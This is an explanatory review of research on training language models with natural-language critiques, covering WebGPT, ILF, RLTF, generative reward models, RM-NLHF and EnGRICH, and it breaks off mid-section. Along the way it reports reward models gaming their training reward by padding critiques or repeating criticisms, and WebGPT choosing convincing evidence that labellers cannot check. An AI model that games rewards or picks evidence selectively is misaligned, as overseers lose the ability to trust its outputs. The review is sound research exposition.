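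Supplying quotations with an answer changes the labeller's task from deciding whether a claim is true, which may take expertise and a long search, to deciding whether a quotation supports it, which mostly takes careful reading. Five quotations of 100 words each take about two minutes to read. Nakano and colleagues also think it is easier to give clear instructions for checking quotations, which should help labellers agree.

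The researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons and trained the reward model on about 16,000 of them. Labellers could add other notes on the answers, but as in the summary project, training used only the final comparison. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and used the reward model to select one. People preferred its answers to those of humans using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The Reddit test left out quotations because the Reddit answers had none.

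The results show that people can train a good question-answering system this way, but not how much the quotations helped. Nakano and colleagues did not directly measure how often WebGPT invented facts in these longer answers, because labellers found subtle inventions hard to spot. WebGPT's mistakes usually came from paraphrasing or combining sources badly, which a labeller can miss even with the right passage on the screen.

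A genuine quotation can also come from a bad source. When asked whether a person who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues warn that users may rely too much on answers because citations make them look more authoritative.

The most serious weakness is that the model chooses the evidence. Training rewards it for quotations that labellers find convincing, even when the rest of the evidence points the other way. Suppose a model reads a 300-page contract and quotes the clause that lets a tenant leave after six months. The labeller can confirm in seconds that the quotation supports the answer. But if another clause 200 pages later removes that right for this tenant, the labeller won't know, because they see only the quotation.

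Nakano and colleagues suggest training models to look for evidence both for and against a claim. In the contract example, a second model would search for clauses that contradict the answer, and the labeller would read two quotations instead of 300 pages. The check then depends on whether the second model finds the later clause.

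## Training a language model directly on critiques

A labeller who finds the later clause in the tenancy contract can write, "The tenant cannot leave after six months, because a later clause removes that right." A person could use this sentence to correct the answer, but a training algorithm cannot use it directly. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine the probability it assigns to each possible next token, to lower a loss, which must itself be a number. Standard RLHF can calculate the loss only from a choice between answers.

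If a model were fine-tuned to write critiques in response to questions, the same way it is trained to write good answers, it would respond to users by criticizing answers they had never seen. Researchers have tried three ways to avoid this: having a model use the critique to write a better answer and training on that answer, training the model to predict critiques as a separate task, or putting the feedback in the prompt and training the model to produce answers that match it.

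### Imitation learning from Language Feedback

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on refinements that a model wrote from 100 human critiques. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), they collected 5,000 critiques and named the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF).

Suppose a Reddit user asks whether to lend her brother money and mentions that he never repaid the last loan. A model summarises the post but leaves out the unpaid loan. A labeller writes the critique, "The summary should mention that he never repaid his last loan." A model reads the post, the summary and the critique, and writes five refined summaries. A language model then picks the one that best follows the critique. The developer fine-tunes the policy to write this refined summary when given only the post.

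Scheurer and colleagues derive these steps from a target distribution, an ideal model that writes good summaries more often than bad ones:

p*(x₁ | c) ∝ exp(β R(x₁ | c))

Here c is the post, x₁ a summary and R its quality, and β sets how strongly the ideal model favours quality. Training should bring the policy as close to p* as possible, as measured by the KL divergence. Nobody can sample from p*, so ILF samples refinements instead and corrects for the difference by giving each one a weight:

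weight = p*(x₁ | c) / q(x₁ | c)

The denominator q is the probability that the whole procedure of answer, critique and refinement produces x₁. Nobody can calculate that either, so Scheurer and colleagues assume that it is the same for every refinement. They estimate R by asking an InstructGPT model whether the new text incorporates the feedback:

R = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose three refinements have an R of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. With β = 1 their weights are 39%, 32% and 29%. With β = 50 the first receives more than 99.99%. Scheurer and colleagues let β go to infinity, which leaves only the best refinement x₁*, and the loss becomes that of ordinary fine-tuning:

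loss = −log π(x₁* | c)

The derivation relates ILF to RLHF with a KL penalty, since both amount to updating a model on evidence about which answers are good. But the assumption about q is strong, because the probabilities of different refinements can differ enormously. The derivation is therefore better as motivation for the method than as a guarantee that it reaches the target.

### What 5,000 human critiques achieved

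Scheurer and colleagues hired 31 labellers through the data company Surge AI. For each post, a labeller compared two summaries, criticised a third and wrote an ideal summary. The critique had to address only the most important shortcoming; 77% concerned missing information and 16% concerned accuracy. Critiques averaged 20 tokens, or about 15 words, so ILF's results are evidence about very short critiques.

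A critique took labellers 182.5 seconds on average, three times as long as a comparison (61.5 seconds) and almost as long as writing an ideal summary (195.5 seconds). This raises the question of whether critiques are worth paying for when labellers could write ideal summaries instead. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on each kind of data. Other labellers then ranked the models' summaries of 698 new posts against summaries written by labellers. The table shows how often each method's summary won, counting ties as half a win.

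| Method | Labeller time per example | Win rate against labellers' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on refinements (ILF) | 183 s | 36.0% |
| Fine-tuning on labellers' ideal summaries | 196 s | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning to write a critique, then a refinement | 183 s | 26.1% |
| Best of 64 InstructGPT summaries, chosen by a reward model | 62 s | 45.1% |
| Best of 64 ILF summaries, chosen by the same reward model | 244 s | 50.8% |

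ILF did about as well as fine-tuning on human-written summaries, even though the human summaries were much better than the refinements. Labellers preferred the human summaries to InstructGPT's first attempts 83% of the time, compared with 69% for the selected refinements. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-3 can imitate refinements more closely. Even before fine-tuning, refinements were more predictable to GPT-3 than human writing.

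Much of ILF's gain also came from imitating InstructGPT's summaries. In an earlier round of ranking, InstructGPT won 22.5% of the time, GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's uncorrected summaries won 27.3%, and ILF won 31.3%, each with a standard error of 1.7 points. The critiques therefore account for about four points of the gain.

The fourth row is the least favourable to critiques. Choosing the best of 64 summaries with a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons did better than ILF with 5,000 critiques, and took a third of the labellers' time. Labellers could have made almost 15,000 comparisons in the 253 hours they spent on the critiques. However, the reward model method has to generate 64 summaries for each request, whereas the ILF model generates one.

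Combining both kinds of feedback gave the best result, and Scheurer and colleagues conclude that each contributes something the other lacks. They may well be right, but they did not try the reward model on summaries from the model trained on ideal summaries. That model performed as well as ILF alone, so the reward model might have improved its results just as much.

### Refinements that ignore the critique

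ILF works only if the refinement fixes the fault that the labeller spent three minutes identifying. Labellers found that a randomly chosen refinement dealt with the critique's main point 49.6% of the time, and the one picked as best out of five did so 57.4% of the time. A model told to improve the summary without a critique fixed the same point 30.8% of the time.

Better selection might help, but selecting well is difficult. The refinement InstructGPT chose beat a random one 56% of the time. Choosing the longest of the five won 65% of the time, probably because most critiques asked for missing information. Choosing by length would work poorly when a critique asked for something shorter.

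Selection also explains part of the difference from the 2022 experiment. In that experiment, the researchers wrote the 100 critiques themselves and often said what the new summary should include. They could therefore pick, from twenty refinements, the one whose text embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) was most similar to the critique's. The model they trained won 51% of comparisons with Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, with a standard error of five points because the test had only 100 posts.

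That result suggested that 100 critiques might be enough to reach human level, but it was not replicated with hired labellers, whose critiques varied more. Choosing refinements by their similarity to the critique then worked no better than choosing at random, and a model fine-tuned on 100 refinements won 19.6% of the time against human summaries, less often than InstructGPT. The later test also used better human summaries, so the two win rates can't be compared directly, but ILF did better than InstructGPT in the first experiment and worse in the second.

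Scheurer and colleagues intended developers to repeat the procedure, with new critiques of the improved model's answers. They tried this with 100 critiques per round. A model trained on three rounds in succession had a win rate of 50.9% against a model trained on 300 refinements from the first round, so neither was clearly better. Training a fresh model on all three rounds' refinements raised the win rate to 55.6%, but the same approach with two rounds gave 48.9%. The researchers suspect that the model trained in stages forgot what it had learned in earlier rounds. With so few examples, it remains unclear whether further rounds of critiques are worth paying for.

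### Learning from a second attempt

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, brought critiques into reinforcement learning. They call their setting Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback (RLTF). The policy answers a question, receives a critique and answers again, and both answers earn a reward. A model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, generated all the critiques, and the policy was the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

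Training a policy to maximise the total reward for its attempts before and after a critique can teach it to use critiques without improving its first attempt. This is a problem because users want a good answer the first time and rarely write critiques. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who tells the truth and who lies, GRPO with two attempts and a critique reached 35.2% first-attempt accuracy, compared with 37.3% for GRPO with one attempt and no critique.

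Song and colleagues' first solution is self-distillation. Distillation means training one model to imitate another. Here the teacher and the student are the same model, but the teacher has read the critique. The policy learns to give the second answer y₁ when it sees only the original question x₀:

update = A × ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

A = R(y₁) − average R(y₀)

The term ∇ log π gives the direction of change in the weights that makes y₁ more probable. The advantage, A, determines how far to move in that direction, or whether to move the opposite way. It compares the reward for the second answer with the average reward for the policy's first answers to the same question.

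The choice of which average to subtract affects whether the policy learns from correct second answers. Suppose that two of eight first answers are right, and that after reading the critiques the policy gets all eight right. GRPO normally subtracts the average reward of the same group, so every second answer would have an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, and the policy would learn nothing from them. Subtracting the average of the first answers instead gives each second answer an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Groups in which every second answer is right become common as critiques get better. If the policy succeeds 95% of the time after a critique, this happens for about two thirds of questions.

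The update also leaves out a correction that the theory requires. The second answer came from a policy that had seen the critique, so estimating what would help without a critique requires weighting each answer by π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁), where x₁ is the prompt x₀ with the first answer and the critique added. This weight is a product of the ratios for each token, so small differences compound. If each of 300 tokens is 2% less probable without the critique, the weight is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.002. If each is 2% more probable, the weight is about 380. A few answers would then dominate the training. Song and colleagues found that leaving the weights out biased the estimate but worked better than any version that kept them, including those that limited their size.

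ILF is close to a special case of this method. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the developer subtracts no average, the policy learns only from successful second answers, which amounts to fine-tuning on them. Song and colleagues tested this as a baseline, and it did worse. When the developer subtracts the average, a failed second answer has a negative advantage and becomes less probable, so the policy also learns from mistakes that fine-tuning ignores.

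### Learning to predict the critique

Their second solution, feedback modelling, trains the policy on the words of the critique. A separate prompt asks for a critique of an answer, so the policy does not confuse criticising with answering. The loss is the usual one for predicting text, and Song and colleagues subtract it from the reward objective J:

objective = J − λ × (−log π(critique | question, answer))

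The number λ sets how much the prediction counts. Song and colleagues argue that predicting critiques improves a model's answers when rewards are rare. Before training, the policy solved 0.1% of Binary Matrix puzzles, so it would need about a thousand attempts to see one success. The failed attempts all earn a reward of 0, but each comes with a different explanation of what went wrong. Predicting these explanations can teach the policy to represent features of the problem that it later needs to find a solution. The paper's proof supports this only for a simplified model that trains on a fixed set of answers.

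The table shows the quality of first answers, without a critique. DAPO and DeepMath are two sets of training problems.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
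| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench (score out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (score out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat both versions of GRPO on every test, but the gains varied widely. On two of the puzzles, accuracy more than doubled. In mathematics, they beat the better version of GRPO by one to six points, and three points on AIME is about one problem out of 30. On Binary Matrix, ordinary reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy from 12.5% to 95.0% once it allowed a second attempt after a critique, so the claim that it fails to absorb feedback does not hold everywhere. Language models graded the creative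 writing, so those scores are not evidence that people would prefer the results.

Self-distillation did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with one-sentence verdicts on whether the answer was correct. Verdicts alone had accounted for more than half of the gain from Critique-GRPO, which also trains on refinements, so how much critiques add beyond a verdict evidently depends on the method and the task.

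Some of the benefit may come from the critic's greater ability. The critic was about 29 times the size of the policy, and its critiques could pass on knowledge the policy lacked. The main comparisons do not include training the policy on the critic's own solutions, so one cannot tell whether critiques work better than worked answers from the same model. Song and colleagues favor critiques because demonstrations are expensive to collect from people and a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. Neither reason applied to their experiment, since the larger critic could have supplied the demonstrations.

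Because feedback modelling teaches the policy to write critiques, the policy can also critique and revise its own answers after training. Accuracy improved over the first few rounds of revision and then levelled off.

Human labellers could hardly replace the critic in this procedure, because the policy keeps changing and needs critiques of its latest answers. If training ran for 100 steps, with eight answers to each of 64 questions per step, it would require 51,200 critiques. At the 182.5 seconds that ILF's labellers needed for 15 words, these would take about 2,600 hours and cost $39,000 at $15 an hour. A large developer could afford this, but the computers would have to wait for 512 critiques after each step. ILF suits human labellers better because a developer can collect all the critiques before training.

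Programs can supply some feedback immediately, such as error messages from running code. Song and colleagues point to *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), in which Hübotter and colleagues also have a model teach itself, partly with these messages. They are reliable and easy to obtain, but a programming assistant can usually still run code after training, so it has less need to learn to do without them. In other projects from 2026, such as Shenfeld and colleagues' *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the teacher receives demonstrations of successful answers instead of criticism.

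### Putting feedback in the prompt

A third group of methods trains the model, without a refinement step, to write answers of different quality, each with a label that describes it. The user then asks for the best kind. In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023), Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel put answers and feedback into one sequence. A training text might contain "Bad:" and the worse of two summaries, then "Good:" and the better one. After training, the user ends the prompt with "Good:". A developer can therefore train on bad answers as well as good ones, using the ordinary loss for predicting text. But a pair of labels such as "good" and "bad" contains no more information than the comparison behind it, and two answers take up more of the context window than one.

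Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, use a wider range of labels in a method called ALT. The model writes several answers to a prompt x, each answer y gets a piece of feedback f, and training minimises

loss = −log π(y | x, f)

with optional terms that keep the model close to its starting point and its answers varied. In the next round, the model writes new answers with the best feedback, such as "Excellent", in front of the prompt. Those answers get feedback in turn, so the model keeps refining what it has learned to associate with the word.

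According to the abstract, ALT matches PPO on summarization with only 20% of the samples. ALT was trained on 19,000 Reddit posts and PPO on 116,000. The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's exactly half the time, and ALT's were shorter, averaging 46 tokens compared with 68.

ALT's summarization experiment used no written critiques, so it is not evidence for them. A reward model trained on human comparisons scored each summary, and a program turned the score into one of five words, from "Excellent" to "Horrible". With five equally common words, each label carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. ALT did not save any human labelling compared with PPO, which used comparisons from the same project. ALT did use fewer posts, but posts are free. It did not save on generating or scoring summaries, because it produced 96 per post and trained on ten of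 them.

The experiment shows that words like "excellent" and "horrible", whose meanings a language model has already partly learned, can work better than arbitrary symbols. Quark, an earlier method that marks the five levels with special tokens that have no prior meaning, won only 36% of comparisons with PPO after training on the same number of posts.

ALT's other successes also relied on short labels. To reduce toxic language, a program turned scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity-rating service, into labels such as "nontoxic". The average of ALT's worst scores was 62% lower than PPO's, but *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* took PPO's figure from earlier work, and Perspective had changed since then. The Quark model scored 0.196 in the older tests and 0.148 when retested. ALT's 0.082 is 45% lower than that newer score. For dialogue, GPT-3.5 gave each answer one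 of four labels, and the share labeled harmless and very helpful rose by 49%.

ALT failed when GPT-3.5 instead wrote free-form critiques of summaries. GPT-4 preferred the trained model to its starting point only 51% of the time, and to PPO 33% of the time. Abadal Lloret and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary, and add that small models with short context windows may struggle with longer feedback. The method itself may also be poorly suited to free-form critiques. "Excellent" can be used as an instruction to produce a good summary of any post, but a critique such as "Mention that he never repaid the loan" makes sense for only one. A model trained on a thousand such critiques never learns a phrase that can be used to request quality in general.

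### Wrong critiques and weak policies

Wrong critiques affect the methods differently. ILF selects refinements by whether they follow the critique, so it can select one that faithfully introduces an error. Self-distillation has some protection because the second answer earns its own reward. If the reward is accurate, a wrong answer caused by a wrong critique gets no positive advantage. That is a reasonable assumption for a puzzle with a known solution, but for an essay the developer needs a reward model or another judge, which brings a risk of over-optimization. Feedback modelling has no such protection, since the policy learns to predict the critique whether or not it is correct.

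*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023) shows how much the accuracy of critiques matters. It applied ILF to a 6.1-billion-parameter model that writes short Python programs. Training with human critiques raised the share of problems the model solved on its first try from about 26% to 36%, while fine-tuning on the correct programs supplied with the problems left it at about 22%. Refinements were much less accurate when the critiques were unhelpful or irrelevant, and critiques written by language models from 2023 or earlier led to far worse results than those written by people. The success of Qwen3's critiques three years later suggests that the gap has narrowed, though Song and colleagues did not compare them with human ones. In the 2023 study, refinements were also less accurate when a critique covered several bugs, which is a problem for long critiques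 even if every point in them is right.

A model can also be too weak to use a good critique. Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The instructions were generated automatically, were always correct, and named the exact words to delete. The 175-billion-parameter model did this correctly 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 8.2%, and the 1-billion-parameter model 1.7%.

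Models of 6 to 8 billion parameters have since learned a good deal from critiques of code and puzzles, so the size a model needs is not fixed. But if a policy fails every first and second attempt, all the rewards and advantages are 0, and self-distillation teaches it nothing, however good the critiques are. Feedback modelling can still change the weights in that case. A developer could also have a stronger model write the refinements, but the policy would then learn from that model's ability as well as from the critiques.

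## Using critiques to train reward models

Developers can also use critiques to improve the reward model. The policy still receives only a number for each answer, so it never has to process or follow a critique.

The reward model in standard RLHF outputs only a score. For the answer about the Moon, it has to account for both the mistake about the Earth's shadow and the three sound paragraphs in a single pass. A generative reward model first writes a critique, such as "The third paragraph is wrong, because the Earth's shadow does not cause the crescent", and then scores the answer or picks the better of two. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the score or choice can draw on the written reasons, which a developer can also read.

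Writing a critique slows the reward model down, since it has to generate perhaps 300 tokens one after another before giving a verdict. Many generative reward models also only compare answers, while training the policy requires a score for each one. One way to get scores is a tournament in which an answer drops out after two losses. For eight answers, this takes at least 14 comparisons, each with its own critique, whereas a standard reward model would output eight scores directly.

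### Critiques as extra input

An early method kept the standard reward model and gave it more to read. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had a language model write a short critique of each answer. The reward model then scored the answer and critique together, with nearly the usual loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen + its critique) − r(rejected + its critique) − margin)

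The margin is larger when the labeller strongly preferred one answer. A reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, trained on 5,000 human comparisons with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, judged 75.0% of the reasoning pairs in RewardBench correctly, up from 54.5% without critiques. On RewardBench as a whole, a larger reward model did better with these 5,000 pairs and their critiques than with 200,000 pairs and no critiques. Ye and colleagues concluded that one good critique is worth about 40 comparisons.

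The figure of 40 is the value of a pair with both of its critiques. GPT-4 Turbo also criticised the test answers, so the reward model always had a stronger model's critique to use when scoring. To see whether the critic's own judgement explained the gains, Ye and colleagues had another of their critics, Command R+, score the test answers directly. It got only 7% of the reasoning pairs right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This check is weak evidence, because Command R+ probably gave many pairs equal scores, which counted as failures.

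The benefit of critiques also depended on the model that wrote them and on the reward model. Critiques from a weak 7-billion-parameter model made the smallest reward model worse. A reward model based on Command R, which had already learned from many preferences, scored 90.3% on the reasoning pairs without critiques and 87.1% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo. Ye and colleagues did not train a policy with any of these reward models.

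In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on its own critiques instead of a stronger model's. Llama-3.1-70B wrote ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers kept only the pairs of answers in which the one people preferred also had the higher average score. They then merged or ranked the critiques and trained the same model first to write critiques and then to score answers using them.

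The reward model that Yu and colleagues trained with critiques scored 89.6 or 90.5 on RewardBench, depending on how they refined the critiques, compared with 86.4 for a standard reward model trained on the same pairs. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques of each answer raised the better result to 91.0. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt the method of Ye and colleagues with the same data and base model, it scored 87.3, less than a point above the standard reward model. The estimate that one critique is worth 40 comparisons evidently does not hold for a strong model with plenty of data.

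The filter used by Yu and colleagues checks that a critic's scores agree with the labeller's choice, but a critic can agree for bad reasons.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

Suppose a generative reward model is choosing between two answers. In 60% of cases its critique is sound and leads to the right verdict, and in the other 40% its critique is flawed and it picks at random. Half of those random picks will be right, so the model will be right 60% + 20% = 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will come with a flawed critique.

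*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found similar rates. It compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same answers and reports that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. The rate was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but some models did worse, with 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a reward model. In mathematics, by contrast, models very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers.

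In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the model correctly preferred an answer that listed several causes to one that mainly blamed Louis XVI's weakness. But it called both answers factually correct and based its choice on structure, whereas the labeller had objected to historical errors in the rejected answer.

"Flawed" here means that the critique shared too few of its main points with the human critique. A critique that identified a real fault the labeller had missed would also count as flawed, so the true rates may be lower. The rates are still high enough to cause trouble in reinforcement learning. If every correct verdict earns a reward of 1, training also makes flawed critiques more probable when they happen to lead to correct verdicts.

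The method proposed in the same work, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus for critiques that match a human one:

reward = −1 if the output breaks the required format

reward = 0 if the verdict is wrong

reward = 1 + λ × match if the verdict is right

A language model extracts the main points of both critiques, leaving out minor complaints, and compares them. The match is 1 if their F1 score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus.

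Suppose λ is 0.5 and the reward model judges the same pair four times. Two verdicts are right and have matching critiques, one is right but has a flawed critique, and one is wrong. The rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0, and their average is 1. GRPO subtracts this average, so the response with the flawed critique has an advantage of 0 and training does not reinforce it. Without the bonus, the rewards would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, and training would reinforce the flawed critique as much as the matching ones.

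The model gets no bonus when its verdict is wrong, however good its critique looks. This keeps it from being rewarded for plausible criticism that doesn't lead to a correct verdict. Removing the rule lowered the average score on seven tests by about half a point.

The bonus depends on a model's ability to tell whether two critiques match. The researchers checked this on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini was right 49.0% of the time when it judged the critiques directly, and 85.7% of the time when it compared their main points with those of the human critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73.5% to 91.8% in the same way. This is good evidence that a human critique helps a model to check another critique, but the sample is small. GPT-5 mini's 85.7% represents 42 correct answers out of 49, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 73% to 93%.

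The reward model also learned to exploit its training reward. When the researchers rewarded only recall, it made as many criticisms as possible, since any of them might match one of the labeller's. They switched to F1, which also penalises criticisms that don't match, but after many more training steps the model began repeating the same criticism. The researchers then told the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition.

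The human critiques in RM-NLHF were the short justifications from HelpSteer3-Preference. A 30-word justification takes two minutes to write at 15 words a minute. RM-NLHF therefore shows what brief reasons can add to comparisons, but not whether long critiques would add more.

### From a few critiques to many pairs

Most comparison datasets contain no critiques. When the researchers gave the bonus only where human critiques existed and rewarded only the verdict elsewhere, the reward model did worse than with no bonus anywhere. They attribute this to conflicting reward signals.

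Their solution is a second reward model, MetaRM, which predicts what the bonus would have been. It reads the question, both answers and the critique, and outputs a number R̂. Training brings this number close to the actual reward on the pairs that have human critiques:

loss = (R̂ − reward)²

On pairs without human feedback, a correct verdict earns 1 + max(0, R̂ − 1). Because the reward model's critiques change during training, MetaRM is trained at every step on new critiques of the pairs with human feedback before it scores critiques of the rest. A version trained only once, at the start, became steadily less accurate.

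A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 164,000 pairs, of which only those from HelpSteer3 had human critiques, averaged 63.4% on seven tests of reward models. The same model trained on verdicts alone averaged 61.6%. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports 64.8% for the model trained with critiques, but that average leaves out one of the seven tests, while the averages for the other models include it. The critiques therefore raised the average by about two points, not the three that the reported figure implies.

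A standard 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork family scored 68.7% on the same tests, well above the generative one. At larger sizes, a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-NLHF reached 73.0%, slightly ahead of the 71.8% scored by a standard reward model with 70 billion parameters. These comparisons are only rough because the models had different origins and training data, but they give a developer who can run only a small reward model no clear reason to prefer one that writes critiques.

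The gain looked larger when the researchers used the 7-billion-parameter reward models to train a policy for 100 steps. On Arena-Hard-V2.0, a newer version of the test of difficult questions, four judge models preferred the answers of the policy trained with RM-NLHF 52.3% of the time on average, and those of the policy trained with the verdict-only reward model 39.4% of the time, with ties making up the rest. The RM-NLHF policy's answers were also shorter, so length does not explain the difference. Its lead ranged from about 6 to 23 points, depending on the judge.

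### Turning critiques into reusable criteria

MetaRM reduces a human critique to one number. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep more of the critique. Of their 60,000 pairs, 12,000 had human critiques from HelpSteer3 and 48,000 had only a verdict.

First, a strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned each human critique into a list of key points that a good critique of those two answers should cover. A smaller model then learned to write such a list from the question and the answers alone, so that it could also do so for pairs no labeller had criticised. Another learned to check a critique against the list and mark each key point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e for the number of points in each group, the critique's score is

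F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the list for the Moon answer has four points. A critique that covers two and omits two scores 4/6, or 0.67. If it covers two, omits one and gets one wrong, it scores 4/7, or 0.57, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission. Statements about anything not on the list don't affect the score, so an invented fault lowers it only if it contradicts one of the key points. This could encourage padding, but the trained model's critiques stayed about as long as those from other methods.

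The reward has the same form as in RM-NLHF, with λ × F1 as the bonus for a correct verdict. The list also helps when every attempt at a pair has failed. All the rewards are then 0, which gives GRPO no training signal, so the reward model revises one of its critiques after seeing the list and the marks, but not the right verdict. If the new verdict is correct, the revision replaces the failed attempt. This is a weak test of the revision because there are only two possible verdicts and all the attempts were wrong, so any revision that changes the verdict passes, whatever its reasons.

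The model that writes the lists keeps learning during training. For pairs with human critiques, it gets more reward if its list ranks the reward model's critiques as the human-derived list would. For the other 48,000 pairs, its list only has to score critiques with the right verdict above those with the wrong one. After training, the reward model works without either helper.

The table shows average accuracy on seven tests for two base models.

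| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH improved on verdicts alone by about three points with both models. RM-NLHF made hardly any difference in these runs, although it had gained two points in its own researchers' experiments. Li and colleagues used different base models and fewer pairs, and they may not have found the best settings for RM-NLHF. Even so, simply adding a score for similarity to the human critique may not produce a gain.

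Li and colleagues also tested the method on Gemma3-12B with one part removed at a time. When they applied the key points only to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the average fell to 67.4, no better than training on verdicts alone. When they froze the model that writes the lists at the start of reinforcement learning, the average fell to 66.7. Almost all the gain from the human critiques therefore came from extending their criteria to other pairs, and the verdicts on those pairs had to help shape the criteria.

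The bonus also improved the critiques, reducing the share of correct verdicts with a flawed critique from 25.8% to 17.1%. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, Li and colleagues varied the number of pairs with human critiques from none to 12,000 out of 60,000, and results improved as the number rose. But Qwen3.7-Max, which is far larger than either model being trained, wrote the first lists and marked the first critiques, so some of the gain may come from its judgement rather than the labellers'.

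Finally, they used the Gemma3-12B reward models to train a 4-billion-parameter policy. Its score on Arena-Hard-V2.0 rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the verdict-only reward model and to 21.4 with EnGRICH. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, its score fell from 84.8 to 83.7 with the verdict-only reward model but rose to 87.1 with EnGRICH.

### Critiques from an expert during training

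In both of these projects, labellers wrote all their critiques before training began. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied what happens if an expert keeps critiquing the policy's latest outputs. They had in mind tasks such as alignment research, where the few people who can judge the results can't judge all of them.

The experiments used two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment in a proposed AI alignment project. Stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, stood in for the human expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each text, then scored it from 0 to 100. A copy of the model being trained served as the everyday reward model, or grader.

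The procedure is a loop:

1. Train the policy against the grader.
2. Stop, at the latest when the expert's scores begin to fall, and have the expert criticise new texts from the policy.
3. Update the grader with these critiques, and return to the first step.

As an upper limit, Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 scored texts and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They measured every other method by how much of that rise it achieved:

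share of the gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (upper limit − starting score)

A method that raises the stories' score by 13.7 points therefore recovers 35%. Setting the upper limit took some judgement, because the policies' output eventually became repetitive and the researchers had to decide where to stop.

### Putting feedback in the grader's prompt

The less resource-intensive way to update the grader is to change its prompt. The expert model read ten texts with their critiques and wrote a rubric for the grader to follow. Ye and Benton generated 10 or 20 such rubrics at a time and kept the three that agreed best with the expert on 800 to 960 other texts. They then trained for 50 steps at a time, collecting 100 more expert scores after each round to check whether the policy had begun to over-optimize. The expert therefore did far more work testing the grader than teaching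 it.

For stories, this method recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert samples, 50 times fewer than direct training, while the grader without feedback recovered 8%. For research plans, it recovered about 35% with 30 times fewer samples, but the grader without feedback had already recovered 39%, so the rubrics did not help. In both tasks, nearly all the improvement came in the first round.

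Copying five of the expert's full assessments into the prompt generally worked worse than using a rubric. Choosing texts on which the grader was uncertain, or on which its assessment differed from the expert's, was no better than picking them at random. As the policy learned to score well with the grader, correcting the grader through its prompt became harder.

### Fine-tuning the grader on critiques

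The other way is to fine-tune the grader to write the expert's whole critique, followed by its score. Ye and Benton did this with different amounts of feedback.

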